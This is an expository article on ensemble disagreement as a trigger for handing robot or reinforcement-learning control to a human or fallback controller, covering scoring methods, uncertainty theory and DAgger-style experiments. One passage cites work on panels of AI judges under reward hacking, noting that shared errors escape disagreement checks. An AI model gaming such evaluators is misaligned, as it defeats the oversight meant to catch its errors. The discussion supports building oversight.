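# Ensemble disagreement as a trigger for handing off control in reinforcement learning and robotics

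## What ensemble disagreement is and how it can trigger a handoff

In reinforcement learning and robotics, an ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, and ensemble disagreement measures how much their outputs differ on the same input. The models, or members, tend to agree on inputs that resemble their training data and disagree on inputs that do not. Engineers can therefore use disagreement to trigger a handoff, in which the system transfers control from its learned policy to a person or to a simpler, more cautious controller. A gate is the rule that triggers the handoff when disagreement passes a threshold. Researchers have built such gates for simulated trucks, robot arms that route cables, and fleets of simulated walking robots.

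A gate is needed because a trained network returns an answer for any input. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) gives the example of a driving agent that learned on a one-way highway and then meets oncoming traffic. The agent still outputs a decision, with no warning. An ensemble can provide the warning without learning from examples of failure, but it requires training and running several models instead of one.

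### What the members disagree about

A policy maps what the agent observes to an action, for instance a camera image to a steering angle. Policies can be trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and collects rewards, or by imitation learning, in which it copies human demonstrations. The policies in an ensemble disagree when they output different actions for the same observation.

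A Q-function estimates the total future reward after taking an action in a state. The total is $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The Q-functions in an ensemble can produce widely different estimates for an action even when they all rank it first.

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned transition function like this, paired with a reward predictor, as the narrow sense of the term "world model". A system can feed each prediction back into the model to predict a sequence of states, called a rollout, without moving anything. Members of an ensemble of dynamics models disagree when they predict different outcomes, such as when one predicts that a pushed cup will slide and another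 predicts that it will tip over.

Disagreement in a policy ensemble trained on demonstrations reflects uncertainty about what the teacher would do. In a Q-ensemble it reflects uncertainty about how good the outcome will be, and in a dynamics ensemble, about what will happen next, but none of these is a direct measure of danger.

### Making the members differ

Identical models never disagree, so the members of an ensemble have to differ. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) draws each committee member, or "student", at random from all the rules that fit the examples seen so far. The algorithm searches for an input that half the students label positive and half negative, then asks the teacher for the correct label. With a large committee, each answer eliminates about half of the remaining candidate rules, which gives about one bit of information. On two toy problems, the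 error fell exponentially with the number of queries, but only as a slow power law with randomly chosen examples. The toy problems had no noise, and some student could always match the teacher exactly, so a split vote could only mean too few examples. Neither condition is guaranteed in robotics, so disagreement there can have other causes. A handoff also requires someone to take control, not just supply a label.

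The standard way to train an ensemble of neural networks comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the whole dataset, shuffled into a different order. Training can reach many different solutions, so the networks learn different functions that fit the data about equally well but can give different predictions outside it. The paper uses five networks by default.

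The older alternative is the bootstrap, which trains each member on its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the original dataset and equal to it in size. The chance that $N$ draws miss a given example is $(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, so a member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this worsened their results, but they tested it on benchmarks that measure prediction quality, and robotics groups have continued to use it. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains its policy ensemble on bootstrapped samples of a human supervisor's actions. Hoel and colleagues get a similar effect by adding each new driving experience to each of ten members' memories with probability one half. They also give every member a second network with fixed random weights, which keeps the members' answers different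 where the data has not made them agree. A gate may plausibly work well with slightly weaker members if they disagree more readily on unfamiliar inputs, but benchmark accuracy can't settle that.

### From outputs to a score

Suppose $K$ members output the numbers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ with mean $\bar a$. The most familiar score is their standard deviation, which *CubeDAgger* (2025) writes as

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)^2}.$$

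Take five members that each output a steering command, with zero for straight ahead. On one stretch of road they output 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.13. The mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation about 0.014. A little later they output 0.30, −0.20, 0.05, 0.40 and −0.10. Now the mean is 0.09 and the standard deviation about 0.23. A gate with its threshold at 0.05 lets the car continue in the first case and hands off in the second. A system that looked only at the mean would steer almost identically both times, although in the second case two of the five members point to the other side of the road. (The 0.05 is arbitrary here; in practice the choice depends largely on how much human help is available.)

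Most robot actions have several components, one per joint or direction. Hoque and colleagues compute the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each component across the members and average the results. In the steering example, which has only one component, the scores are 0.0002 and 0.052. Averaging can understate disagreement about a single component. If an arm's action has seven components and the members differ only about the gripper, the score is a seventh of the gripper's variance.

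*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the largest distance between the next states that any two members predict. For the steering commands, the largest distances would be 0.04 and 0.60. A single outlying member can determine this score, which is useful if that member detects something the others miss, but unhelpful if it was just badly trained. The largest distance also tends to grow as members are added, so a threshold tuned for four members will not suit ten.

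For Q-functions, Hoel and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the mean, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. They divide because a standard deviation of 2 is large when the expected total reward is 4 but trivial when it is 200. The ratio would work poorly for steering, because the mean command is near zero when a car drives straight, and dividing by it would make the score very large.

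All three scores need numbers that can be subtracted. For discrete actions, such as "left" or "right", *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead uses Shannon entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the options. It computes the entropy from a single classifier's output, so strictly this is not ensemble disagreement. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a recent robot-arm system, does not use an ensemble either. It draws two action proposals from one policy with different random noise and measures the gap between them. In tests, failed runs showed large gaps more often than successful ones. But because both proposals come from one set of weights, the gap reflects how varied the network's learned actions are for the scene, which is not necessarily the same as its uncertainty from limited training data.

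### Ignorance and chance

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the task itself. If a robot has never encountered a glass door, its uncertainty about the door is epistemic and more data would resolve it, but no amount of data would resolve its aleatoric uncertainty about the roll of a die.

The deep-ensemble recipe shows where disagreement fits. Each of $M$ members outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and also a variance $\sigma_m^2$, its own estimate of the noise. With $\mu_*$ for the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction rearranges to

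$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 .$$

The first term is the average noise the members predict, a rough measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is their disagreement, which is usually used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A handoff gate should respond mainly to the second term, because a person can't predict a die roll any better than the robot can but very likely knows what a glass door is.

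The distinction matters for Q-functions too. A lane change next to an erratic driver may end well or badly by luck, so the reward varies widely between attempts, but all ten members may still agree on its average. Hoel and colleagues distinguish the variance of the return from the uncertainty of the estimate. The two can never be separated perfectly, because noise in a small dataset also makes members disagree. Agreement doesn't prove that the members are correct, since members trained on the same data can share a mistake.

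### Why policies drift, and who decides to step in

Unfamiliar inputs are a particular problem for policies that copy demonstrations. A good human driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the data contains few examples of a car near the edge. A policy trained on this data makes a small error, reaches a position the driver never demonstrated, makes larger errors there, and drifts further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it runs by itself. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes grew only in proportion to $T$.

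Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states that it visits, including the bad ones.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action that he or she would have taken.
4. Add the labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The learner is taught in the states its own errors lead to. The guaranteed bound grows in proportion to $T$ if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps.

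With DAgger, people find it hard to name the right action for a robot they are not driving, and the robot may crash while the learner drives. The original algorithm can let the expert act part of the time, but it chooses those moments at random, regardless of danger. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) replaces the random choice with two conditions. The learner may act only if the squared distance between its mean action and the expert's, called discrepancy, is at most $\tau$, and the variance among the ensemble members, called doubt, is at most $\chi$. Measuring discrepancy requires the expert's action at that moment, but doubt can be computed from the ensemble alone, so the robot can use it to call a person who is busy elsewhere.

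A system is robot-gated if it uses doubt, or any other automatic score, to decide when to call for help. In a human-gated system, a person watches and decides when to take over. The best-known human-gated method, HG-DAgger, is still in use. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, includes a version in which an operator monitors execution and intervenes when a correction is needed. That version trains only on stretches where the human supplied every action, to exclude the hesitation and abrupt movements around the switch in control. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) compares HG-DAgger with EnsembleDAgger on a physical robot. Human gating requires continuous attention, which a few people cannot give to many machines.

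Robot-gated methods also need a rule for returning control to the robot. ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, hands control to a person when the ensemble variance is too high or when a learned Q-function estimates too low a chance of completing the task. The second condition covers situations that are familiar but leave little room for error, such as holding a utensil near someone's mouth. The robot regains control only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the estimated risk has dropped below a stricter limit than the one that triggered the handoff. Without the gap between these limits, control could switch rapidly back and forth.

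### Three different events called stopping

Researchers say a system "stops" when its ensemble disagrees, but they use the word for events with very different consequences. In the most literal case, a real robot halts or yields to a person. Its surroundings keep changing while the person notices, understands and acts. A false alarm takes up the person's attention unnecessarily.

Switching to a fallback controller doesn't require a human. In Hoel and colleagues' simulation, a truck first discards every action whose coefficient of variation exceeds a limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest mean value. If no actions remain, it stays in its lane and brakes hard, at 4 m/s². Disagreement can therefore change the truck's behavior without triggering the fallback. The scheme is only as safe as its fallback, and braking hard in dense traffic has its own risks. A fallback can also be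 brief. Chen and colleagues' RESETTLE system executes one corrective action, then returns control to the original policy.

The third event occurs only in rollouts imagined during training, so no real machine halts and nobody takes over. In the method of Kidambi and colleagues, four dynamics models predict the outcome of each imagined step. If the largest gap between their predictions exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state named HALT, which carries a heavy penalty. The policy therefore learns to avoid regions where the models are unreliable, and after training it runs without this check. Success with this method is evidence that disagreement can reveal model error, but only indirect evidence that a handoff would help.

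### Yardsticks for a gate

Evaluating a gate requires sorting runs by whether they would have failed or succeeded without it. The detection rate is the share of failing runs in which the gate raises an alarm before the failure. The false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful runs in which it raises an alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure.

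If 10 of 100 runs would fail, and the gate raises an alarm in 8 of those and in 18 of the 90 good runs, its detection rate is 80%, its false-alarm rate is 20% and its balanced accuracy is 80%. A gate that never raises an alarm would be right in 90 of the 100 runs, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. Even the first gate would send the person on call 26 alarms, of which only 8 are real.

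Two studies can also use the same word for different counts. *AutoIntervene* (2026) counts a normal run once if it contains any unnecessary handoffs, while other studies count false alarms per step. A gate with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently, will interrupt about 87% of good runs that last 200 steps. Once a person has taken over, nobody knows whether the robot would have succeeded alone. To measure false alarms cleanly, researchers can have the gate log its alarms without triggering a handoff, so that the policy continues to success or failure. This is easy in simulation but can be expensive with hardware.

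A high detection rate means little without lead time, since an alarm a fifth of a second before a collision counts as a detection but comes too late to help a human driver. Success rates can also mislead, because a robot that called for help at every step could have a perfect success rate. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, ask that evaluations specify how they treat retries, aborted runs and human assistance.

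## Theory: what disagreement reveals about error and what it cannot

A gate is useful only if disagreement is related to error. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1995) derives an exact relation between the two for squared error.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose $M$ members output $f_1, \dots, f_M$ for one input, the correct answer is $y$, and the system acts on the mean $\bar f$. Each member's error splits into two parts, $f_i - y = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$. Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(\bar f - y)$ times the average of $f_i - \bar f$, which is zero because $\bar f$ is the mean. The rest rearranges to

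$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 .$$

The squared error of an ensemble's mean prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call ambiguity. A running robot can compute only the disagreement, because the other two terms require the correct answer.

The left side can't be negative, so the average member error is at least as large as the disagreement. In the earlier steering example, the five members had a variance of 0.052, so their root-mean-square error was at least 0.23, whatever the right command was. The bound holds for any five functions, however badly trained. The largest-distance score gives a similar bound. If two members predict next states a distance $d$ apart, at least one of them is off by $d/2$ or more.

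This guarantee applies to the members, but the robot executes their mean. If the right command was 0.09, the mean was perfect and a handoff would have been a false alarm. The formula subtracts disagreement from the average member error, so for a given level of member error, more disagreement means a better mean. Krogh and Vedelsby conclude that designers should want their networks to disagree, whereas a gate treats disagreement as a sign of error. Both can be right because the average member error changes from input to input. On unfamiliar inputs it usually rises with disagreement, and the error of the mean rises too if the members share part of their error.

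In a small experiment, Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to approximate a square wave and found a strong but imperfect correlation between disagreement and error. They then built up a training set from a single example, each time adding whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed about most. The resulting ensembles had lower error than ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples, and varied less between runs.

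The formula requires squared error and an ordinary average. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves similar decompositions for other losses, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification, each with a suitable way of combining the members. Counting right and wrong answers doesn't allow such a decomposition, because the effect of disagreement then depends on the correct label. Suppose three members vote brake, brake and continue. If braking is right, the majority is right although one member is wrong, so combining them helped. If continuing is right, the majority is wrong although one member was right, so combining them hurt. A gate for discrete actions gets the same split vote in both cases.

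### Errors that all members share

Suppose the correct value is 0 and three ensemble members predict 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02. The mean is 1.00 and its squared error is 1, but the disagreement, measured as variance, is only 0.00027. If the correct value were 1.00, the disagreement would be the same and the mean would be perfect. No formula or threshold applied to these outputs alone can distinguish the two cases. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that strongly biased networks learn very similar functions and therefore agree even outside the training set. For example, if every demonstration took place on dry roads, all members may learn the same braking distance and still agree on it on black ice, where it is too short.

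*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) expresses the same result geometrically for panels of AI judges that score a model's responses, treating the judges' scores as one vector. Averaging keeps the component in which all scores move together, and disagreement measures only the perpendicular component. Detecting a shared error therefore requires an external anchor or an additional assumption. In robotics, the human's own action can be the anchor. If the human would have chosen 0 in the example above, EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy condition would catch the error, but its doubt condition would let the robot continue.

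An error shared by all ensemble members can show up in their noise estimates even when they agree. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of epistemic uncertainty estimates, describes a deep ensemble trained on synthetic data with almost no noise. The members had a systematic bias, and the resulting errors were absorbed into their noise estimates, which were too high, while disagreement stayed low. A gate that responds only to disagreement would miss the excess predicted noise, the only visible sign of the problem.

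### Partly shared errors

Real members probably share some of their error and not the rest. Treat each member's error as a random quantity with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two members. The variance of the mean is the sum of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, divided by $M^2$:

$$\frac{M s^2 + M(M-1)\,r s^2}{M^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right].$$

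*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) proves this for models trained from different random seeds. Subtracting it from the average member error, $s^2$, gives the expected disagreement:

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)(1-r)\,s^2 .$$

The same expression follows from the more general formula of Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, when all members have the same average prediction. For five members with $s = 1$:

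| Correlation $r$ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The individual members have the same error in every row. From the first row to the last, the error of the mean grows more than fourfold while disagreement falls to a tenth. A gate with its threshold at 0.3 would typically hand off control in the first row, where the mean is fairly accurate, and continue in the last, where it is inaccurate. Adding members barely helps. With 100 members and $r = 0.9$, the error of the mean is 0.90 and disagreement is 0.10.

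High correlation between members' errors is tolerable if it is constant. With $r$ fixed, disagreement and error are both proportional to $s^2$, so they rise together, and tuning the threshold accounts for the ratio between them. The danger is that the correlation may be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on the data used for tuning. How often this happens has to be measured, but two recent experiments give some reason for concern. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared disagreement with prediction error in a dynamics model trained from five random seeds. The correlation between the two was 0.678 on situations like those a task policy produces, but 0.027 with random actions, which took the model away from its training data. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), networks that process graph-structured data learned such similar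 functions that they kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and their errors grew. That may be partly peculiar to graph networks.

For models trained on the same dataset from different seeds, *Understanding Random Forests* also interprets $r$ as the share of the variance that comes from the choice of dataset. The remaining share, $1-r$, comes from the seeds, and disagreement measures only this share. Suppose a team trains a policy on 50 demonstrations. With a different 50, the policy might steer quite differently, and this sensitivity is much of what people mean by "too little data". Disagreement among five networks trained on the same 50 demonstrations doesn't measure it. Bootstrapped members, like those in ThriftyDAgger, differ partly in their data, so their disagreement should reflect some of it.

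Training the members together to lower $r$ works badly for deep networks when the objective is only to minimize the error of the mean. Brown and colleagues describe an adjustable objective with this at one extreme and separate training of each member at the other. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that jointly trained members shift their outputs in opposite directions, so that the shifts cancel in the mean. On the image benchmark ImageNet, five jointly trained networks classified 62.7% of images correctly, compared with 68.1% for five trained separately. A gate would also lose most of its value, because members that have learned to differ on familiar inputs give no clear signal on unfamiliar ones.

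### Members as samples from a posterior

The usual justification for treating disagreement as a sign of ignorance is Bayesian. A prior assigns a probability to each candidate function before any data is seen. Updating the prior on the data gives a posterior, in which functions that fit the data well are more probable than before. If the ensemble members were independent draws from the posterior, the variance of their predictions would estimate the posterior variance, a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty.

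There is some evidence for treating the members of a deep ensemble as samples from a Bayesian posterior. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that image classifiers trained from different random starts differ much more in their predictions than snapshots from a single training run do. But nothing in training ensures that these different functions appear in proportion to their posterior probability. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), reports that deep ensembles consistently outperform approximate Bayesian methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though they may still miss many of them.

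Ensemble disagreement is a weak signal of error in regions without any data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has received only zero rewards. Every bootstrap sample of its experience also contains only zeros, so all the Q-functions may learn to predict zero everywhere, leaving no disagreement even in states the agent has never visited.

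Randomized prior functions give each ensemble member $k$ a second network $p_k$ with fixed random weights. The member's output is $f_k + p_k$, and training adjusts only $f_k$ to make the sum fit the data. Where there is data, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, so the members agree. Elsewhere, $f_k$ is not trained to compensate, so the different $p_k$ keep the members' outputs apart. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, a version of this method produces exact samples from the posterior. Each sample is the sum of a random function drawn from the prior and a correction, which is fitted with a penalty on its size after fresh noise is added to the training targets.

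For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Osband and colleagues built a task in which the agent must make $N$ correct moves in a row, each with a small penalty, to earn a reward. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ attempts. In tests with $N$ up to 60, only the ensemble with prior functions, which are fixed random networks, learned the large versions, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Disagreement guided exploration in this task, not handoffs, but Hoel and colleagues' driving ensemble uses the same kind of fixed random networks.

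When an ensemble uses prior functions, the size of its disagreement far from data depends on how large the designer makes them. In ordinary ensembles, the scale of the initial weights implicitly plays the same role. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyzes a linear model in which the data leaves some directions undetermined. Along those directions, the members keep their initial random weights. If the initial weights have scale $\alpha$ and the prior has scale $\tau$, disagreement is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the exact posterior variance. Initial weights a tenth as large as the prior implies would therefore make disagreement 100 times too small.

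A constant factor does little harm to a gate, because it leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged and tuning the threshold on real runs compensates for it. In the paper's other case, which is worse, the training objective completely determines the solution. All members then converge on it, disagreement falls below the true uncertainty, and no threshold can recover the lost signal.

### Ensembles of very large networks

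Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples and can fit their data exactly. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study this regime with random-feature models, which are roughly networks where training changes only the last layer. All ensemble members train on the same $N$ examples, and each has its own $D > N$ random features. Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many members is identical to a single model with infinitely many features.

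Disagreement now measures how much predictions would change if the model were bigger, because the variance around the mean is the expected squared gap between one member and the infinitely wide model. More data may or may not reduce that gap.

In one special case the Bayesian reading survives. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance at an input $x$ is

$$v(x)\,\frac{c}{D-N-1},$$

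where $v(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model, and $c$ is the same for all inputs. The ranking of inputs is then right, although the scale is arbitrary: with 6 examples, going from 200 features to 400 halves the disagreement without any new data. With more realistic features the proportionality fails. Dern and colleagues plotted both quantities for ReLU features, the kind most neural networks use, and the two curves differed substantially across the input range. A threshold can't correct for that, because the ranking itself may be wrong.

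It is unclear how far this carries over to robot policies. The proofs don't cover networks in which all layers are trained, or ensembles whose members are trained on different data. However, in the accompanying experiments on house prices, ensembles of ordinary neural networks performed about as well as single networks the size of the whole ensemble. Disagreement can still be useful without a clean interpretation if the inputs on which a larger model would answer differently also tend to be those the current model gets wrong.

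### A guarantee for asking a demonstrator

The theory above concerns single predictions, but a handoff rule has to work over a lifetime of decisions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a guarantee for an imitator that can ask a demonstrator to act in its place. Unlike DAgger's analysis, theirs allows an environment that never resets, so it covers cases like driving, where a crash can't be undone.

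The imitator starts with a countable list of candidate policies, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the candidates that gave the chosen action a high probability. At every step, the imitator then does the following:

1. Rank the candidates by current weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those above it.
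2. For each action, take the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it.
3. Choose each action with that lowest probability, and with whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator.

If three candidates have weights 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and $\alpha$ is 0.02, the second stays because 0.29 is more than $0.02 \times 0.99$, and the third drops out because 0.01 is less than 0.02. The first candidate would brake with probability 0.9 and continue with probability 0.1, while the second would brake with probability 0.6 and continue with probability 0.4. The minimums are 0.6 for braking and 0.1 for continuing, so the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3. If both candidates gave each action probability 0.5, the minimums would add up to 1 and the imitator would never query. The rule therefore responds only to disagreement about the demonstrator's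 behavior, not to randomness in that behavior. Each surviving candidate also limits the probability of every action, regardless of its weight, whereas a variance would dilute the effect of a single candidate that disagreed with the rest.

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, $|A|$ the number of actions and $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$. The first theorem is

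$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink toward zero, though the total number of questions may still be infinite. A second theorem shows that the true policy stays among the surviving candidates forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. As long as it does, the imitator's behavior converges to the demonstrator's, and events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. The bound on the probability of such events is the one that matters for safety, but it tightens slowly as the event becomes rarer.

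The constants are enormous. With two actions, $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, the true policy is retained with probability at least 99%, but the first bound is about $5 \times 10^{19}$. A robot making ten decisions a second could ask for help at every step for longer than the age of the universe without exceeding the bound. In practice, the number of requests can be far smaller. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with 531,441 candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, roughly 4% of the occasions when a client wanted a recommendation, and no client quit.

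### What a handful of networks satisfies

The ambiguity decomposition holds exactly for an ensemble of five policies if their actions are continuous and the robot executes the mean, so a large variance proves that some members are wrong. A small variance is evidence of small error only under assumptions that are much harder to meet. One is that the members' errors are independent, which is implausible for networks with the same architecture and training data. Another is that the members are posterior samples, which nobody has shown outside the linear Gaussian case, even with prior functions.

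The guarantee for asking a demonstrator depends on the true policy being among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often infeasible. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires an estimate of the true policy's prior weight, and they have no general method for making one. In the restaurant simulation, one of the half-million candidates was exactly right, but five trained networks almost certainly don't include a perfect copy of a human driver. The networks also have no posterior weights, so the ensemble has no principled way to discount a member that keeps predicting badly.

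The missing true policy matters most because the imitator learns only when it asks. If the true policy is among the candidates and still has enough weight, its disagreement with any wrong consensus triggers a question. When five networks share a mistake, there is no disagreement to trigger one, so the imitator never receives the example that would correct them. Asking at random moments as well, even when the members agree, would eventually expose the mistake but would also cause some unnecessary interruptions.

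The safety bound also requires that an action have the same effect whoever chooses it. That is reasonable for restaurant recommendations by email. In a moving car, however, the human needs time to take over, and the same braking command has a different effect two seconds later.

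## Experiments with policy ensembles that call in a teacher

In the early experiments with these gates, the teacher was a computer program that responded within the same timestep, so there was none of the delay of a human takeover. The experiments tested whether a gate triggers a handoff at the right moments, but not whether a person could react in time.

### Measuring the distance to the teacher

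Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, a version of DAgger in which a driving network gives up control when its steering would differ too much from the teacher's. Steering commands ran from −1 to 1, and the limit was a difference of 0.05 (0.0025 when squared). Because checking this directly requires the teacher's action, they trained a second, smaller network, the safety policy, to predict from the driving network's internal features whether the difference would exceed the limit.

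The experiments used a car-racing simulator. The driving network received only a camera image, while the teacher could read other cars' positions from the simulator. With the safety policy on, a network trained only on demonstrations drove the test tracks perfectly, and the teacher drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. A human driver would need at least a second of warning. In another run, the safety policy learned to predict deviations that far ahead, with similar results.

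Distance from the teacher's action is a poor measure of danger. The same steering error is harmless in the middle of an empty road and serious next to a wall, so a single limit is too strict on the open road and too loose near the wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) made this criticism in *DropoutDAgger* and took the learner's uncertainty into account. They kept dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units, on while the learner was acting. They ran the network many times on each observation and compared the proposed actions with the teacher's. In their test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the learner could act only if at least 60% of its proposals fell within a set distance of the teacher's action. Learner and teacher together scored about as well as the teacher alone, even with noisy observations, and the learner improved about as fast as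 with other versions of DAgger. The rule still needs the teacher's action at every step.

### EnsembleDAgger step by step

EnsembleDAgger, published a year later by the same group, uses separately trained networks instead of dropout and replaces the single test with two rules. The discrepancy rule, with limit $\tau$, comes from SafeDAgger. The doubt rule, which limits the variance of the members' actions to $\chi$, is new. The expert controls the first episode, and the ensemble trains on the recording. In later episodes, the learner acts when it satisfies both rules, and the expert acts otherwise. The expert's action is added to the dataset in either case, and the ensemble retrains after each episode.

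Menda and colleagues say that checking doubt first saves queries, since the expert is needed for the comparison only when doubt is low. But when doubt is high, the expert has to act anyway, so the full rule needs the expert at every step. The results for the doubt rule alone are therefore the most relevant to handoffs to an absent expert.

Ideally, the learner could deviate freely from the expert when far from danger and hardly at all when near it. The robot has no direct measure of danger, but a sensible expert keeps a safe distance from it, so states unlike those in the demonstrations are more likely to be close to failure. Ensemble variance is high in such states, so the doubt rule uses it as a proxy for danger. The two fixed thresholds roughly approximate a limit on discrepancy that would tighten gradually as doubt rises.

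### The pendulum

Menda and colleagues used a simulated pendulum for their first experiment because its state is just an angle and an angular velocity, so they could map every state in which a rule let the learner act. The expert was a formula for the torque that brings the pendulum to rest. The torque was limited, so even the expert could not recover from some states.

The learner was an ensemble of ten networks. To compare the rules fairly, Menda and colleagues searched before every episode for values of $\chi$ and $\tau$ that would let the learner act in the same share of the state space under each rule. They enlarged that share as training went on.

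The doubt rule used its budget on states near those the expert had already labeled. The learner carried the pendulum to the edge of this familiar region, and then the expert took over. The discrepancy rule spread its budget across the state space, including many dangerous states where the learner's action happened to match the expert's. Such a match is weak evidence that the two will agree in the next state. Over the three episodes shown, the learner trained with the doubt rule could bring the pendulum to rest by itself from a much larger set of starting states than the learner trained with the discrepancy rule.

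Solving for thresholds before each episode is impractical on a real robot, so a second test fixed them in advance at $\chi = 0.001$ for the doubt rule and $\tau = 0.1$ or $0.05$ for the discrepancy rule. A failure meant the pendulum left the region from which the expert could recover. In 30 repetitions of six training episodes, the doubt rule had no failures and the learner improved fastest. Both versions of the discrepancy rule had failures, and the stricter version had fewer but slowed learning.

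Zero failures in 30 repetitions is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10% per repetition. The budgets were also no longer equal. The discrepancy rule let the learner act in a region many times larger than the doubt rule did, so the doubt rule's safety record may partly reflect its strictness. Strictness can't easily explain the faster learning, however, because a learner that rarely acts usually sees few new states.

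### The running cheetah

HalfCheetah is a harder test, with 18 observed quantities and six action components. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the learner was an ensemble of five small networks. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each rule alone and five pairs of thresholds for the combined rule, and ran each setting 100 times over seven rounds of training.

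During training, they recorded the learner's score alone and its joint score with the expert. A permissive gate gives the learner more varied experience but lowers the joint score. For the same loss in joint score, the doubt rule produced the better learner. Adding the discrepancy rule always raised the joint score, and at one setting ($\tau = 0.5$, $\chi = 0.05$) it slightly improved the learner too.

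The score is the distance run, and the task does not define failure, so a high joint score is only indirect evidence of safety. Menda and colleagues also compared doubt with the exact discrepancy, which is computed from the expert's action. They did not test it against SafeDAgger's learned prediction, the version that can run without the expert.

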